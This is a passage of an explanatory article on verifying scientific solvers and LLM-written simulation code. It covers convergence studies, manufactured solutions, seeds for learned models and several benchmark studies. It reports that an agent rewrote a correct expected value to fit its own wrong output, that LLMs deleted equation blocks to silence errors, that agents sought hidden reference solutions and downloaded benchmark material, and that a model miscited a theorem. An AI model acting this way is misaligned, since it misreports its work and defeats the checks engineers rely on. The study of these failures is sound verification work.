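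For a method of order p and a refinement ratio r, the 3 becomes rᵖ − 1. Many people skip this factor and report the difference between the solutions on two grids as the error, which can be misleading. Roy shows that a difference of 5% corresponds to an error of about 0.7% for a third-order method with r = 2, but about 9% for a first-order method with r = 1.5.

With a third grid, the user can measure p instead of assuming it. The midpoint value for h = 1/40 is 1.000514. The differences between values on successive grids are 0.006206 and 0.001545. Their ratio is 4.02, so p = log(4.02) / log(2), or about 2.0.

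The extrapolated value is only an estimate, and the true value is about as likely to lie above it as below. Roache's grid convergence index therefore multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. He recommends a factor of 3 with two grids, or 1.25 if three grids confirm the theoretical order. For the finest rod grid, a factor of 1.25 gives a margin of 0.00064, which covers the actual error of 0.00051. The smaller factor can be inadequate when the theoretical order isn't confirmed. In one of Dovelos's tests, where the observed order was only 1.09, the band with a factor of 1.25 narrowly missed the true value, while a factor of 3 included it.

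The same procedure gives midpoint values of 0.998283, 0.992137 and 0.990608 for the program with the 1.01 bug. The observed order is 2.0, as theory predicts, and the extrapolated value is 0.9901 with a margin of 0.0006. But the finest-grid result is wrong by about fifteen times that margin, because the program converges to the solution of −1.01 u″ = f. Richardson extrapolation only compares the program's results with each other, so it can't reveal this error. Roy therefore insists that code verification come first.

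Dovelos shows the same thing on a realistic problem, the electrical impedance between an electrode in heart tissue and a grounded boundary. The true value is 93.95 ohms. He introduced five one-line bugs into a correct solver, one at a time:

| Bug | Impedance in ohms |
|---|---|
| One boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
| Conductivities of blood and tissue swapped | 136.7 |
| Only the bottom of the electrode switched on | 390.9 |
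| A factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |
| A geometric weight missing | 0.393 |

The results of all five faulty programs converged as the grid became finer, so every program would have passed a grid study. A user might notice that 0.393 is absurd, but probably not that 94.16 is wrong.

### What changes for a learned model

A trained network has no grid to refine. The nearest equivalents are more training data and a larger network. Besides the lack of a known convergence rate, Jakeman and colleagues describe two problems with these substitutes. There is no general rule for how much wider or deeper the network should become as the data grow, so it is unclear what a properly refined network would be. The error also often levels off because training gets stuck at a solution that is good only compared with nearby ones.

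That last difficulty undermines the test. On the rod, an error that stops shrinking reveals the 1.01 bug. But if a network's error falls from 4% to 2%, 1.5% and 1.4% as the training data repeatedly double, the leveling off may be due to how the network trains rather than a bug.

Refining the network's mesh doesn't restore the test either. *Interpolating Neural Operator (INO)* (2026) compares several neural operators, which are networks that turn one function into another, such as a map of conductivity into a map of temperature. On a diffusion problem, one common type had an error of 0.6% on a mesh of 65 × 65 points, 5.5% on 129 × 129 and 17% on 513 × 513. Another type's error stayed at around 6% on all three meshes. A conventional solver that behaved in either way would fail verification.

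Some learned models have convergence theory, including Gaussian processes, polynomial chaos expansions (which approximate an output with polynomials in uncertain inputs) and certain operator methods. Jakeman and colleagues consider convergence tests feasible for these. For all other models, they still want modellers to run the tests and publish the results. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, for instance, quadrupling the data halves the error. A modeller who sees that pattern can estimate how far extra data would reduce the error and judge whether the network needs changing.

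They say that solution verification of a learned model now usually means scoring it on test data kept out of training. They consider this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. Until better theory exists, they recommend measuring how much the error changes with factors that shouldn't affect it.

### Varying the seed and the training sample

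Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining a model with different seeds, starting points and training samples, and reporting the spread of errors on independent test data. The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and so fixes the random part of training.

Changing only the random seed can change the error a lot. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) reports ten training runs on the same data for a problem much like the rod, but on a disc. The error averaged 0.24% and ranged from 0.16% to 0.32%. A researcher who published only the best run would understate the typical error by a third, and could claim an improvement over a competitor who reported a typical run of the same method. On a harder problem with a rubber-like material, the errors ranged from 12.7% to 13.9%, a much smaller spread relative to the error.

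The effect of the random seed on error varies widely between studies. *Interpolating Neural Operator (INO)* found that one operator's error changed by up to a factor of 4.5 over three initialisations. Near the end of training, the same operator's error also changed by up to a factor of 8 between evaluations, so the result also depends on when training stops. In *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet* (2025), by contrast, the standard deviation over five seeds was mostly at least ten times smaller than the error itself. It is therefore necessary to try a few seeds to find out whether they matter. How many to try depends partly on how much computation each run takes. *Strategies for training point distributions in physics-informed neural networks* (2025) used 200 consecutive seeds for each of five ways of placing the training points, which is practical only for small networks.

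In the largest study of these effects, *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators on problems where they could evaluate the right answer directly, so none of the measured error came from an inaccurate reference solution. The initial weights often accounted for the largest share of the variation in error, though the share depended on the type of network and on how densely the training outputs covered the domain. The ranking of network types could also reverse with the number and placement of those output points, so the type that does best on a dense regular grid may do worse than another on sparse data. This supports Jakeman and colleagues' advice to prioritize the network size and amount of data intended for actual use.

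Yen and colleagues also warn against varying only the seed. Ten networks trained on the same examples share any gaps in those examples, so they can agree closely and all be wrong in the same place. Even a good estimate of the average error could be a poor guide to the error for a particular input.

Varying both the seed and the training set can help a modeller decide what to do next. Suppose a glaciologist trains a network on 500 runs of her glacier program. If five seeds give errors between 1% and 3%, while five different sets of 500 runs with one seed give errors between 1.4% and 1.6%, then another 500 runs will probably help little. She should work on the training procedure first. The opposite pattern would suggest collecting more runs.

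### Recovering a model with known parameters

Jakeman and colleagues also recommend a test that more closely resembles a manufactured solution. The modeller gives a model random parameters, uses it to generate artificial data, trains a fresh copy on those data, and checks whether the copy recovers the original parameters or at least the original predictions. Because the data come from a model of the same form, a perfect fit exists. This rules out one common explanation for a large error, that the network could not represent the answer.

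The test is strictest for models that training can fit exactly. Suppose the model is a quadratic and the random draw is y = 2 − 3x + 0.5x². Fitting ten data points without noise must recover 2, −3 and 0.5 to almost as many digits as the computer stores. If the program returns 2, −3 and 1, it is missing a factor of ½.

Neural networks need more care because different parameters can give identical predictions. For example, the network y = 1.3 tanh(0.7x) gives the same output if both numbers become negative. With ten such units in one layer, reordering them and flipping their signs produces about 3.7 billion equivalent sets of parameters. The modeller should therefore compare predictions instead of parameters, using inputs that weren't in the artificial data.

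A failure is harder to interpret than it was for the rod. Training may have stalled even though the program is correct, so the modeller has to repeat the test with other seeds. If some runs recover the predictions and others don't, the optimiser is the likely cause. If none do, a bug is more likely.

Code can also pass this test despite a bug, because the same code normally generates the artificial data and fits them. If it accidentally skips a layer, for example, it does so both times and still recovers the remaining parameters. A modeller can reduce this risk by computing a few of the artificial data points with a separately written program.

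For some problems, a single prediction can be checked without any convergence theory. In Dovelos's electrode problem, the solver or network supplies a voltage field and a current field that conserves charge exactly. A small separate program uses them to calculate an interval that must contain the true impedance for the stated equation. The program rejected or refuted all five buggy solvers described above. For networks designed to produce suitable fields, the intervals were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it. Dovelos compared them with a common statistical method that sets 90% intervals from errors on earlier examples. Outside the training range, the statistical method's intervals contained the true value in none of 14 tests.

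This is a stronger result than any number of seeds can give, but it comes from a preprint about one linear, steady problem. For networks that freely predicted the voltage at each point, the intervals were correct but too wide to be useful.

### An audit of 71 solvers

The classical tests can still be used on conventional solvers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of their use. It assembles 71 standard numerical schemes, covering eight families of equations, as examples for training LLMs to write solvers. A bug in these examples could have spread to the programs the LLMs wrote.

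Their protocol is to refine the grid and check that each scheme's results converge, run schemes on manufactured solutions, and compare results with published reference data. As in the rod example, they use manufactured solutions because these detect wrong signs and faulty difference formulas that self-convergence cannot.

For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen, they chose a travelling sine wave as the solution:

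| Scheme | Theoretical order | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| Lax–Friedrichs | 1 | 0.99 |
| Rusanov | 1 | 1.00 |
| MUSCL–Rusanov | 2 | 1.97 |
| Lax–Wendroff | 2 | 1.99 |
| MacCormack | 2 | 1.99 |
| Spectral | faster than any power | levelled off |

The levelling off of the spectral scheme's error isn't suspicious here, because the error was already below one part in a million. For Darcy's equation, which describes flow through porous rock, the error fell from 0.00112 to 0.00028, 0.00007 and 0.0000175 as the grid spacing halved three times, an observed order of convergence of 2.00.

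These are good results for the schemes they cover. Cai and colleagues describe the manufactured-solution results as representative and list them for six of the 18 Burgers schemes and for the one grid formula that all eight Darcy solvers share. The Darcy test used rock with smoothly varying permeability, but the training problems include checkerboards and channels. Permeability that jumps from one square to the next can lower the order of accuracy, and Roy lists non-smooth solutions as an unsolved problem for the method. An order of 2.00 in the smooth test therefore provides little evidence about the error on a checkerboard.

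The collection also contains a program named after multigrid, a method of solving linear equations, but according to the paper the program uses a different method, conjugate gradients. Testing against a manufactured solution wouldn't reveal this, because both methods solve the same equations and give the same temperatures or pressures. The mismatch matters only to someone who wants to use the program to teach an LLM what multigrid looks like.

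Cai and colleagues consider the evidence adequate for their purpose and say that a comparison with independently verified programs would be a natural next step.

### The equation may still be wrong

A solver can pass all these tests and still give the wrong temperature for a real rod, just as the glacier program missed the sliding. Suppose the rod loses heat through its sides at a rate equal to its temperature. The correct equation is then −u″ + u = f, and with the same heating the midpoint temperature is π²/(π² + 1), or 0.908. The verified program converges at the expected rate to 1, which is 10% too high.

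The manufactured solution cannot expose this error because the tester derived the source term from the same equation, without the heat loss. The same is true if an LLM both chose the equation and wrote the program. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a program for simulating plasmas, calls code verification "a purely mathematical exercise" that is not concerned with whether a model can explain experiments. Someone has to measure the rod's temperature to discover the missing heat loss.

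## Checking scientific code written by an LLM

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM for a program that solves −u″ + u = f, the equation for a rod that loses heat through its sides, and the LLM leaves out the + u term. She can find this mistake without measuring a real rod, because the program solves a different equation from the correct one she gave. But running the program isn't enough to reveal the mistake, because it finishes without an error message and draws a smooth temperature curve.

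### Programs that run but solve the wrong equations

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulating heat, flow, deformation and other physics together. A MOOSE user writes an input file in which each equation block adds one term and each boundary block adds one boundary condition, so a script can read the file and reconstruct its equations. Song and colleagues did this for 220 problems, compared each result with an expert's file for the same problem, and scored the match from 0 to 1. Missing terms lowered the score more than wrong coefficients did.

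Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the files and then repaired them using MOOSE's error messages. After the repairs, 74% to 83% of the 220 files ran, but 39% to 40% of the 220 both ran and scored below 0.85. If a score below 0.85 counts as wrong, about half of the files that ran were wrong. The test for running was lenient, since a file could pass if no error appeared within two seconds.

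Some of these mistakes come from the repairs. When a block refers to a material property that the file doesn't define, an LLM often deletes the block. This gets rid of the error message but also removes a term from the equation. If the deleted block contained the time derivative, the program calculates only the rod's final temperature and not how it warms up.

Song and colleagues illustrate such silent failures with a simulation of a substance diffusing around a hole. Five faulty versions converge without a warning, each with a different error: the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it, the source is missing, the material is uniform when it should vary, the program skips to the steady state, or the initial concentration is wrong.

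Giving the LLM a list of mismatched terms worked better than giving it error messages. For Sonnet 4.6, the share of files that ran and scored at least 0.85 rose from 43% to 60%, but another 31% ran and scored below 0.85. Ordinary users have no expert's file to compare with, so the system uses a list of terms that an LLM extracts from the user's request. If the LLM overlooks the heat loss in the request, it will leave it out of both the list and the program. The engineer can guard against this by reading the list, which is much shorter than the program.

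The comparison also penalizes wrong numbers only lightly. Of 766 imperfect files that LLMs wrote without feedback, 12.5% had only wrong coefficients or material values, and these files still scored 0.94 on average. A missing ½ like the one in the glacier program could easily go undetected. To catch it, someone has to run the program on a problem with a known answer.

### Letting an agent run the convergence study

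A coding agent is an LLM that can run programs and revise them after seeing the output. The engineer can ask one to run the whole convergence study with a manufactured solution, but she should check the derivation of the source term herself.

Suppose the agent chooses u = sin(πx) and derives the source term from the equation in its own program, the one without heat loss. It gets f = π² sin(πx), and the program passes with an observed order of 2. If the engineer derives the source term from the equation she asked for, she gets f = (π² + 1) sin(πx), and the same program fails:

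| Grid spacing | Error, source term from the program's equation | Error, source term from the requested equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0083 | 0.110 |
| 1/20 | 0.0021 | 0.104 |
| 1/40 | 0.0005 | 0.102 |

Feedback from residuals has the same weakness. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews systems that write solvers and revise them automatically. One system, CodePDE, repairs programs that crash or return invalid numbers, then refines the promising ones according to their measured performance. Another, AutoNumerics, starts on coarse grids and uses error messages and residuals as feedback. A residual near zero shows that the program solves some equation, but the engineer has to check that it is the equation she intended.

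In *PDE-SHARP*, Fazliani and Udell (2025) measured the convergence orders of generated solvers. In their system, an LLM analyses the equation and writes 32 candidate solvers, and three other LLMs select and improve the best ones. To find the order, they typically ran each solver with grid spacings h, h/2 and h/4. Most LLM-generated solvers reached only first order.

Some correct schemes are first order, but they need more computation to reach high accuracy. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes a grid 100 times finer, compared with 10 times for a second-order scheme. First order suggests a bug only if the program's scheme should have a higher order, as when the rod program read f one grid point off. The engineer can interpret the order only if she knows which scheme the LLM chose. Two of the five test problems also form shocks, near which even correct second-order schemes usually drop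 to first order. The LLMs date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may choose better schemes.

The same experiments show how inaccurate reference data can make a program worse. One test problem was a wave that travels without changing shape, for which the exact solution is the initial wave shifted along. The reference data came from a numerical solver with errors of its own, so solvers that used the exact solution scored an error of about 0.1%. Given these scores, the LLM judges replaced the exact solution with a numerical scheme that matched the reference data better. The lowest measured error fell to 0.05%, but the new program was further from the true solution of the equation. Given residuals instead, the judges settled on a program that shifts the wave exactly.

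Fazliani and Udell also prompted GPT-4o for checks suited to each problem. Its suggestions included checking that densities stay positive, that energy does not grow in a viscous fluid, and that the flow out of each cell balances the source inside it. These checks take little compute and don't require a known solution, but a program that solves the wrong equation can pass many of them. For example, the rod program without heat loss gives positive temperatures that peak in the middle, as the correct program does.

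### Seventeen finite element tasks

The finite element method divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations approximately on each. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested how well LLMs write finite element programs and tests for those programs. It used 17 tasks, including the stress in permanently deformed metal, the bending of thin plates, cracks opening along an interface and the vibration of solid structures. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, so each model wrote 85 programs.

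The model receives a Python function's name and inputs along with a detailed description of the calculation, down to the order in which to number the points. For some tasks it also receives finished helper functions. In the basic "single-pass" setting it writes the program in one reply and can't run it. The benchmark then runs the program on fixed inputs and counts it as correct only if its outputs agree with those of a reference program on every input.

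In a separate part of the study, the models wrote tests, and Hamdi and colleagues ran each one on the reference program and on programs with deliberate faults. A test succeeds only if it accepts the reference program and rejects all the faulty ones assigned to it. Requiring both rules out tests that accept every program or reject every program.

The three rod programs without heat loss show how this works. One is correct, one has its difference formula multiplied by 1.01, and one reads f one grid point off:

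| Test | Correct program | Multiplied by 1.01 | f read one point off | Does the test succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures are positive | passes | passes | passes | No, it accepts both faults |
| Error at h = 1/40 is below 0.0001 | fails | fails | fails | No, it rejects the correct program |
| Observed order is between 1.9 and 2.1 | passes | fails | fails | Yes |

A successful test has shown only that it catches those faults. It may still miss others, such as a program that reads f backwards.

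The models that wrote the best programs did not write the best tests:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns measure different things, so Astra's scores don't mean that it is equally good at both, but the rankings are still informative. Fable 5.1 came first at writing programs, but about half of its tests rejected the correct program or accepted a faulty one. Luna wrote correct programs only slightly more than half the time but ranked third for tests. An engineer who picks a model because it codes well shouldn't assume that it also checks code well. When an LLM's test fails, she has to consider that the test may be wrong, because changing a correct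 program to pass a wrong test will break it.

Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one meshing task in all five trials. Almost all of them failed a task about the functions that describe a triangular plate element, with only four correct programs in 75 attempts. An overall score of 87% is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success on a particular problem.

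### One success in three, or three in three

When an LLM succeeds only some of the time, its usefulness depends on whether the user can recognise the successes. Hamdi and colleagues report two measures. Pass@3 estimates the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ the probability that all three do. With c successes in n trials, the estimates for one task are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

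Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from a.

In the paper's example, a model succeeds in three of five trials, a success rate of 60%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials. Every choice includes at least one success, because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one choice consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

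Five trials give only a rough estimate for a single task. If the model's true success rate were 60%, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, and the probability of succeeding in all three would be 0.6³, or 22%. The published figures average the estimates over all 17 tasks, so they vary less.

Pass@3 is the relevant figure for an engineer who can tell a correct program from a faulty one, since she can ask for three programs and keep a correct one. Few engineers can do this perfectly. Suppose her tests pass every correct program but catch only 80% of the faulty ones, and she takes the first of three programs that passes. If each program has a 60% chance of being correct, she gets a correct program 85% of the time, a faulty one 11% of the time, and nothing 3% of the time. Asking for more programs would reduce the 3%, but she would need better tests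 to reduce the proportion of accepted programs that are faulty.

Pass³ matters more to someone who uses the same system repeatedly without checking each result.

Hamdi and colleagues also let six models run and revise their code before submitting it. The models worked in either SimpleAgent, which can only run Python and submit, or OpenHands, a general coding agent that can use files, a command line and a browser. For Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 90.6% to 96.5% and Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. With OpenHands, its Pass³ was 78.8%, the highest of any single agent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass³ at about 38%, so Luna found a correct program more often when given several attempts but didn't become more consistent.

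Letting the model run code sometimes made results worse. Kimi K3 solved one crack task in all five single-pass trials, but with OpenHands it used up its token budget all five times without submitting anything.

Agents with tools can also contaminate a test by looking up material from the benchmark. In preliminary runs, some OpenHands agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated them from those files. The agents kept internet access, and some downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository, which contained tasks from an earlier version. Testers should keep reference solutions off any machine or website the agent can reach.

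### What the agents' own checks missed

The six models submitted 926 programs in the two agent set-ups, and 249 of them, or 27%, failed the benchmark. In all 249 cases the agent had run some checks of its own. Hamdi and colleagues classified what was wrong with those checks:

| Problem | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
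| Agent treated general properties as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as whether the stiffness matrix was symmetric. Its program also failed on the distorted mesh. |
| Test shared an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected stresses. |
| Agent changed the test to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong result. |
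| Agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that returned negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible. |
| Test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one run can have several problems. The first two occurred together in 137 runs, in which the agent tried only a few easy cases and checked them too loosely.

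The single-pass test-writing scores are weak evidence about coverage, because the prompt specified what each test should examine, which an agent checking its own program has to decide for itself.

Three LLM judges labelled each run independently and gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. A fourth LLM decided the labels for the other 145, so the percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. The study also didn't label the successful runs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested just as narrowly, so the figures don't show how far the failure rate would fall if agents tested more broadly.

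### Why a shared error goes unseen

An LLM that misreads a specification can cause the same kind of false pass as the glacier test that compared 88 with 88.

For example, a steel bar with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and a hardening parameter of 50 gigapascals might stretch elastically up to a stress of 200 megapascals and then deform permanently. At a strain of 0.002, the stress should be 240 megapascals if the hardening parameter relates stress to permanent strain alone. An agent that assumes it relates stress to total strain gets 250. If the agent makes the same assumption when calculating the expected value, the test compares 250 with 250. The two values would match at any other load too, so neither more tests nor a stricter tolerance would expose the mistake.

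A test is independent if its expected value comes from a source that is unlikely to share the program's mistake. For the steel bar, this could be a worked example in a textbook, a laboratory curve or an older program written by someone else. An expected value from a new conversation with the same LLM is less independent, because the LLM may misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way again. A different LLM may help, but it was probably trained on many of the same texts.

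This also explains why changing the test is so harmful. When Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected stress, it turned a working test into one that shared the program's error. A failed test means the program and the expected value disagree, so the agent should check the specification to find out which is wrong before changing either.

### A separate coder and tester

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try splitting the work between two agents. The coder writes the program. The tester works from the same specification and can run a compiled version of the program, but can't see the coder's source code or conversation. The tester keeps its tests from one version to the next, sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests, and alone decides when to submit.

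With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the two models scored 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass³. With the roles reversed, they scored 91.8% and 84.7%. In single-pass trials, Astra scored 68.8% on Pass³ and Fable scored 79.4%.

One run shows how a tester can find errors that the programmer's own check misses. Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution in which the material deforms uniformly. The error was about 10⁻¹¹. But like the flow between sliding plates, a uniform deformation is an undemanding test, because many parts of the program can have no effect on the answer. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance. The inside should have moved with it but didn't, and Fable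 traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark.

Hamdi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, and it covers only one pair of models, with 85 trials in each arrangement. They didn't run either model alone as an agent, so we can't tell how much of the gain over single-pass trials came from the separate tester and how much from being able to run code. The difference between the two arrangements is also small, at six failed programs against ten. It doesn't show that Fable is the better tester, especially since its tests did much worse in the single-pass trials.

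The study's percentages are based on narrow evidence, with only 17 tasks from one field and five trials each. The agents also had fixed budgets. The two agent set-ups differed in several ways, so we can't tell from their scores which feature helped. Agreement with a reference program on selected inputs is also a weaker standard than convergence at the expected rate. The paper recommends adding known solutions and convergence studies to the benchmark.

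### Asking an LLM whether the code is right

An engineer could ask another LLM whether the finished program solves her equation. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check in *Solver to System*. They took 32 solvers for heat, waves and fluids, and made a faulty copy of each by changing a sign, adding a term or disabling a step. They then gave eight open-weight models the code, the equation, a description in words and some numerical output, and asked whether the four agreed.

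The models reported a disagreement for 63% of the items with faulty code, but also for 47% of those in which everything agreed. If half of an engineer's programs were faulty, only 57% of these warnings would be about faulty programs, which is little better than chance. If one in ten were faulty, only 13% would. The models missed disagreements most often when the code was faulty. When the numerical output came from the faulty solver instead, they reported a disagreement 88% of the time.

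In a second experiment, two Gemini models judged solvers first by reading the code and then after running it. Running it helped the weaker judge more. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning gained 9.3 percentage points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash with extended reasoning was already right 93% of the time and gained 1.9. The faults in this experiment produced symptoms such as runaway growth, false oscillations and invalid numbers, so these rates may be too optimistic for mistakes that produce none of these, such as a missing heat-loss term.

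The LLM can also correctly reject a program but give the wrong reason. Even with extended reasoning, 31% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for correctly rejected programs missed every real fault, while Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one. When valid programs contained misleading comments from a solver for a different equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning accepted only 25% of them, even after running the code.

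Fazliani and Udell include an example of such a misdiagnosis in a report on one of their solvers. The program chose its time step as the smaller of two limits, one for diffusion and one for a chemical reaction. An LLM judge blamed the reaction limit for making the steps a thousand times too short and removed that limit, but the time step stayed at 4.77 × 10⁻⁷. Calculating both limits would have shown why, since the diffusion limit was 4.77 × 10⁻⁷ and the reaction limit was at least 0.5.

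An LLM's reading of the code is therefore most useful for identifying possible errors that the engineer can test for. For example, if the LLM says that the heat-loss term is missing, the engineer can easily check this by looking at the relevant line and by running a test with a manufactured solution.

### Accepting a program

An engineer who has to decide whether to use such a program could proceed as follows:

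1. **Write down the problem before asking for code.** List every term, coefficient, unit, boundary condition and initial condition. For the rod, the list includes the heat loss and the temperature at each end.
2. **Compare the list with the code.** Ask the LLM which line implements each item, then look at the lines and ignore the comments. Repeat this after every repair, because the LLM may have deleted a term to get rid of an error message.
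3. **Run a convergence study.** Derive the source term from the list, not from the program. For the rod with heat loss, u = eˣ is convenient because −u″ + u = 0, but this makes f zero everywhere and so can't show whether the program reads f correctly. Using u = e²ˣ instead gives f = −3e²ˣ, with end temperatures of 1 and 7.389. Require the order that the chosen scheme should have.
4. **Cover the intended use.** Add the kinds of shapes, loads, materials and time spans that the program will meet. If the real part has a distorted mesh, a test on a perfect cube isn't enough.
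5. **Get some expected values from elsewhere.** Use a textbook, an older program or a hand calculation, and record where each value came from.
6. **Test the tests.** Make copies of the program and put a fault in each, for example by flipping a sign, dropping a term or multiplying a coefficient by 1.01. If a faulty copy passes every test, add one that catches it.
7. **Settle failures from the specification.** Don't let the LLM change an expected value or a tolerance without a reason that would hold even if the program had passed.
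8. **Test the final file.** Rerun everything on the exact version that will go into use, including after changes that look harmless.

The amount of checking should depend on the risk. For a rough estimate that someone will check anyway, the first three steps may be enough. If a design depends on the program alone, a second person should write the expected values without seeing the code.

For the rod program, the sixth step takes a few minutes. The engineer removes the heat-loss term from a copy of the code and reruns the e²ˣ test. If the test still passes, she probably derived its source term from the wrong equation.

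## Building a set of questions with known answers

The engineer who tested the rod program could calculate the answer to her e²ˣ test. The refrigerant company's chemists can't calculate what rate constant a 1974 paper gives, so they have to collect questions and establish each answer separately. They need questions like the ones the company has, with correct answers that the LLM hasn't seen, and few cheap sources provide all of that.

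### Where the answers can come from

| Source | Cost | Main weakness | Example for the refrigerants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and published tables | Almost none | The LLM has probably read them | The rate constant of a common refrigerant |
| A formula with fresh numbers | Low, once someone has written the generator | The questions all look alike | A passage reporting a rate drawn at random |
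| The tester's own unpublished results | Low, if they already exist | Few, and all from the tester's specialty | A report from the company's laboratory |
| Other people's answers, sealed until the test is over | High, because someone has to recruit contributors and keep the secret | Each question works only once | A rate that another laboratory has measured but not published |
| Answers that arrive later | Low, apart from the wait | They may come too late for the decision | A measurement planned for the spring |

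With a generator, chemists can produce a thousand passages with random rates in an afternoon, but the passages will be cleaner than real papers.

Nobody, including the tester, can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. This makes unanswered questions good for testing predictions, like a glacier's speed next summer. They are of little use to the refrigerant company, which wants an LLM to read existing papers.

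### CASP, a sealed test in biology

Proteins are chains that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and biologists would like to calculate the shape from the sequence of the chain. They have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet made public.
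2. The organisers release the sequences.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors score the predictions blind and rank the groups.

CASP scheduled its 2026 sequence releases from late April to the end of July and set a submission deadline of 31 August. According to PDBj, the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank, contributors may not reveal their data in a paper, preprint, database entry or talk before that deadline. In return, the organisers invite them to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

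*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that the 2024 round had 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups. It also says that AlphaFold2, a deep-learning program, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020. That claim is convincing because AlphaFold2 could not have trained on the structures in the test.

CASP results vary with the kind of target, and an average would hide the difference. According to the preprint of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the 2024 entrants missed no folds of single protein domains. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. CASP also reports signs of a plateau in some key areas.

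Targets with sealed answers can still be atypical. In its call for the 2026 round, PDBj asks for structures that prediction methods struggle with, so a score from that round won't show how well the methods do on an average protein.

### First Proof, a sealed test for LLMs

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own mathematical research. Most came from lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem. The team had a proof for each question, roughly five pages or less, that had never appeared online or in a talk. They encrypted the proofs and gave everyone about a week to try the questions, with unrestricted web access.

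*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six of Google's, although experts disagreed about one. In the team's own tests, the best public models had proved only two. The companies ran their own systems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the gap came from better unreleased models or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said nobody had intervened in its run.

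In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, with one attempt and a limit of 24 hours. Contributors first tried their problems on several LLMs, under terms that prevented the providers from keeping the text, and dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. An expert checked each human proof, and two or three referees then graded each anonymised AI proof. A proof with an error could still pass if the referee was confident that another mathematician could fix it without a further check. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, absence from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

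On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six and missed a seventh because of a server error. It is a harness, meaning software that calls LLMs many times and checks their work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ProofCouncil mainly relied on, passed on five.

The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting the proof from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. One followed the paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. An unpublished problem can therefore still be close to something in the training data. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that would have settled the question and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it.

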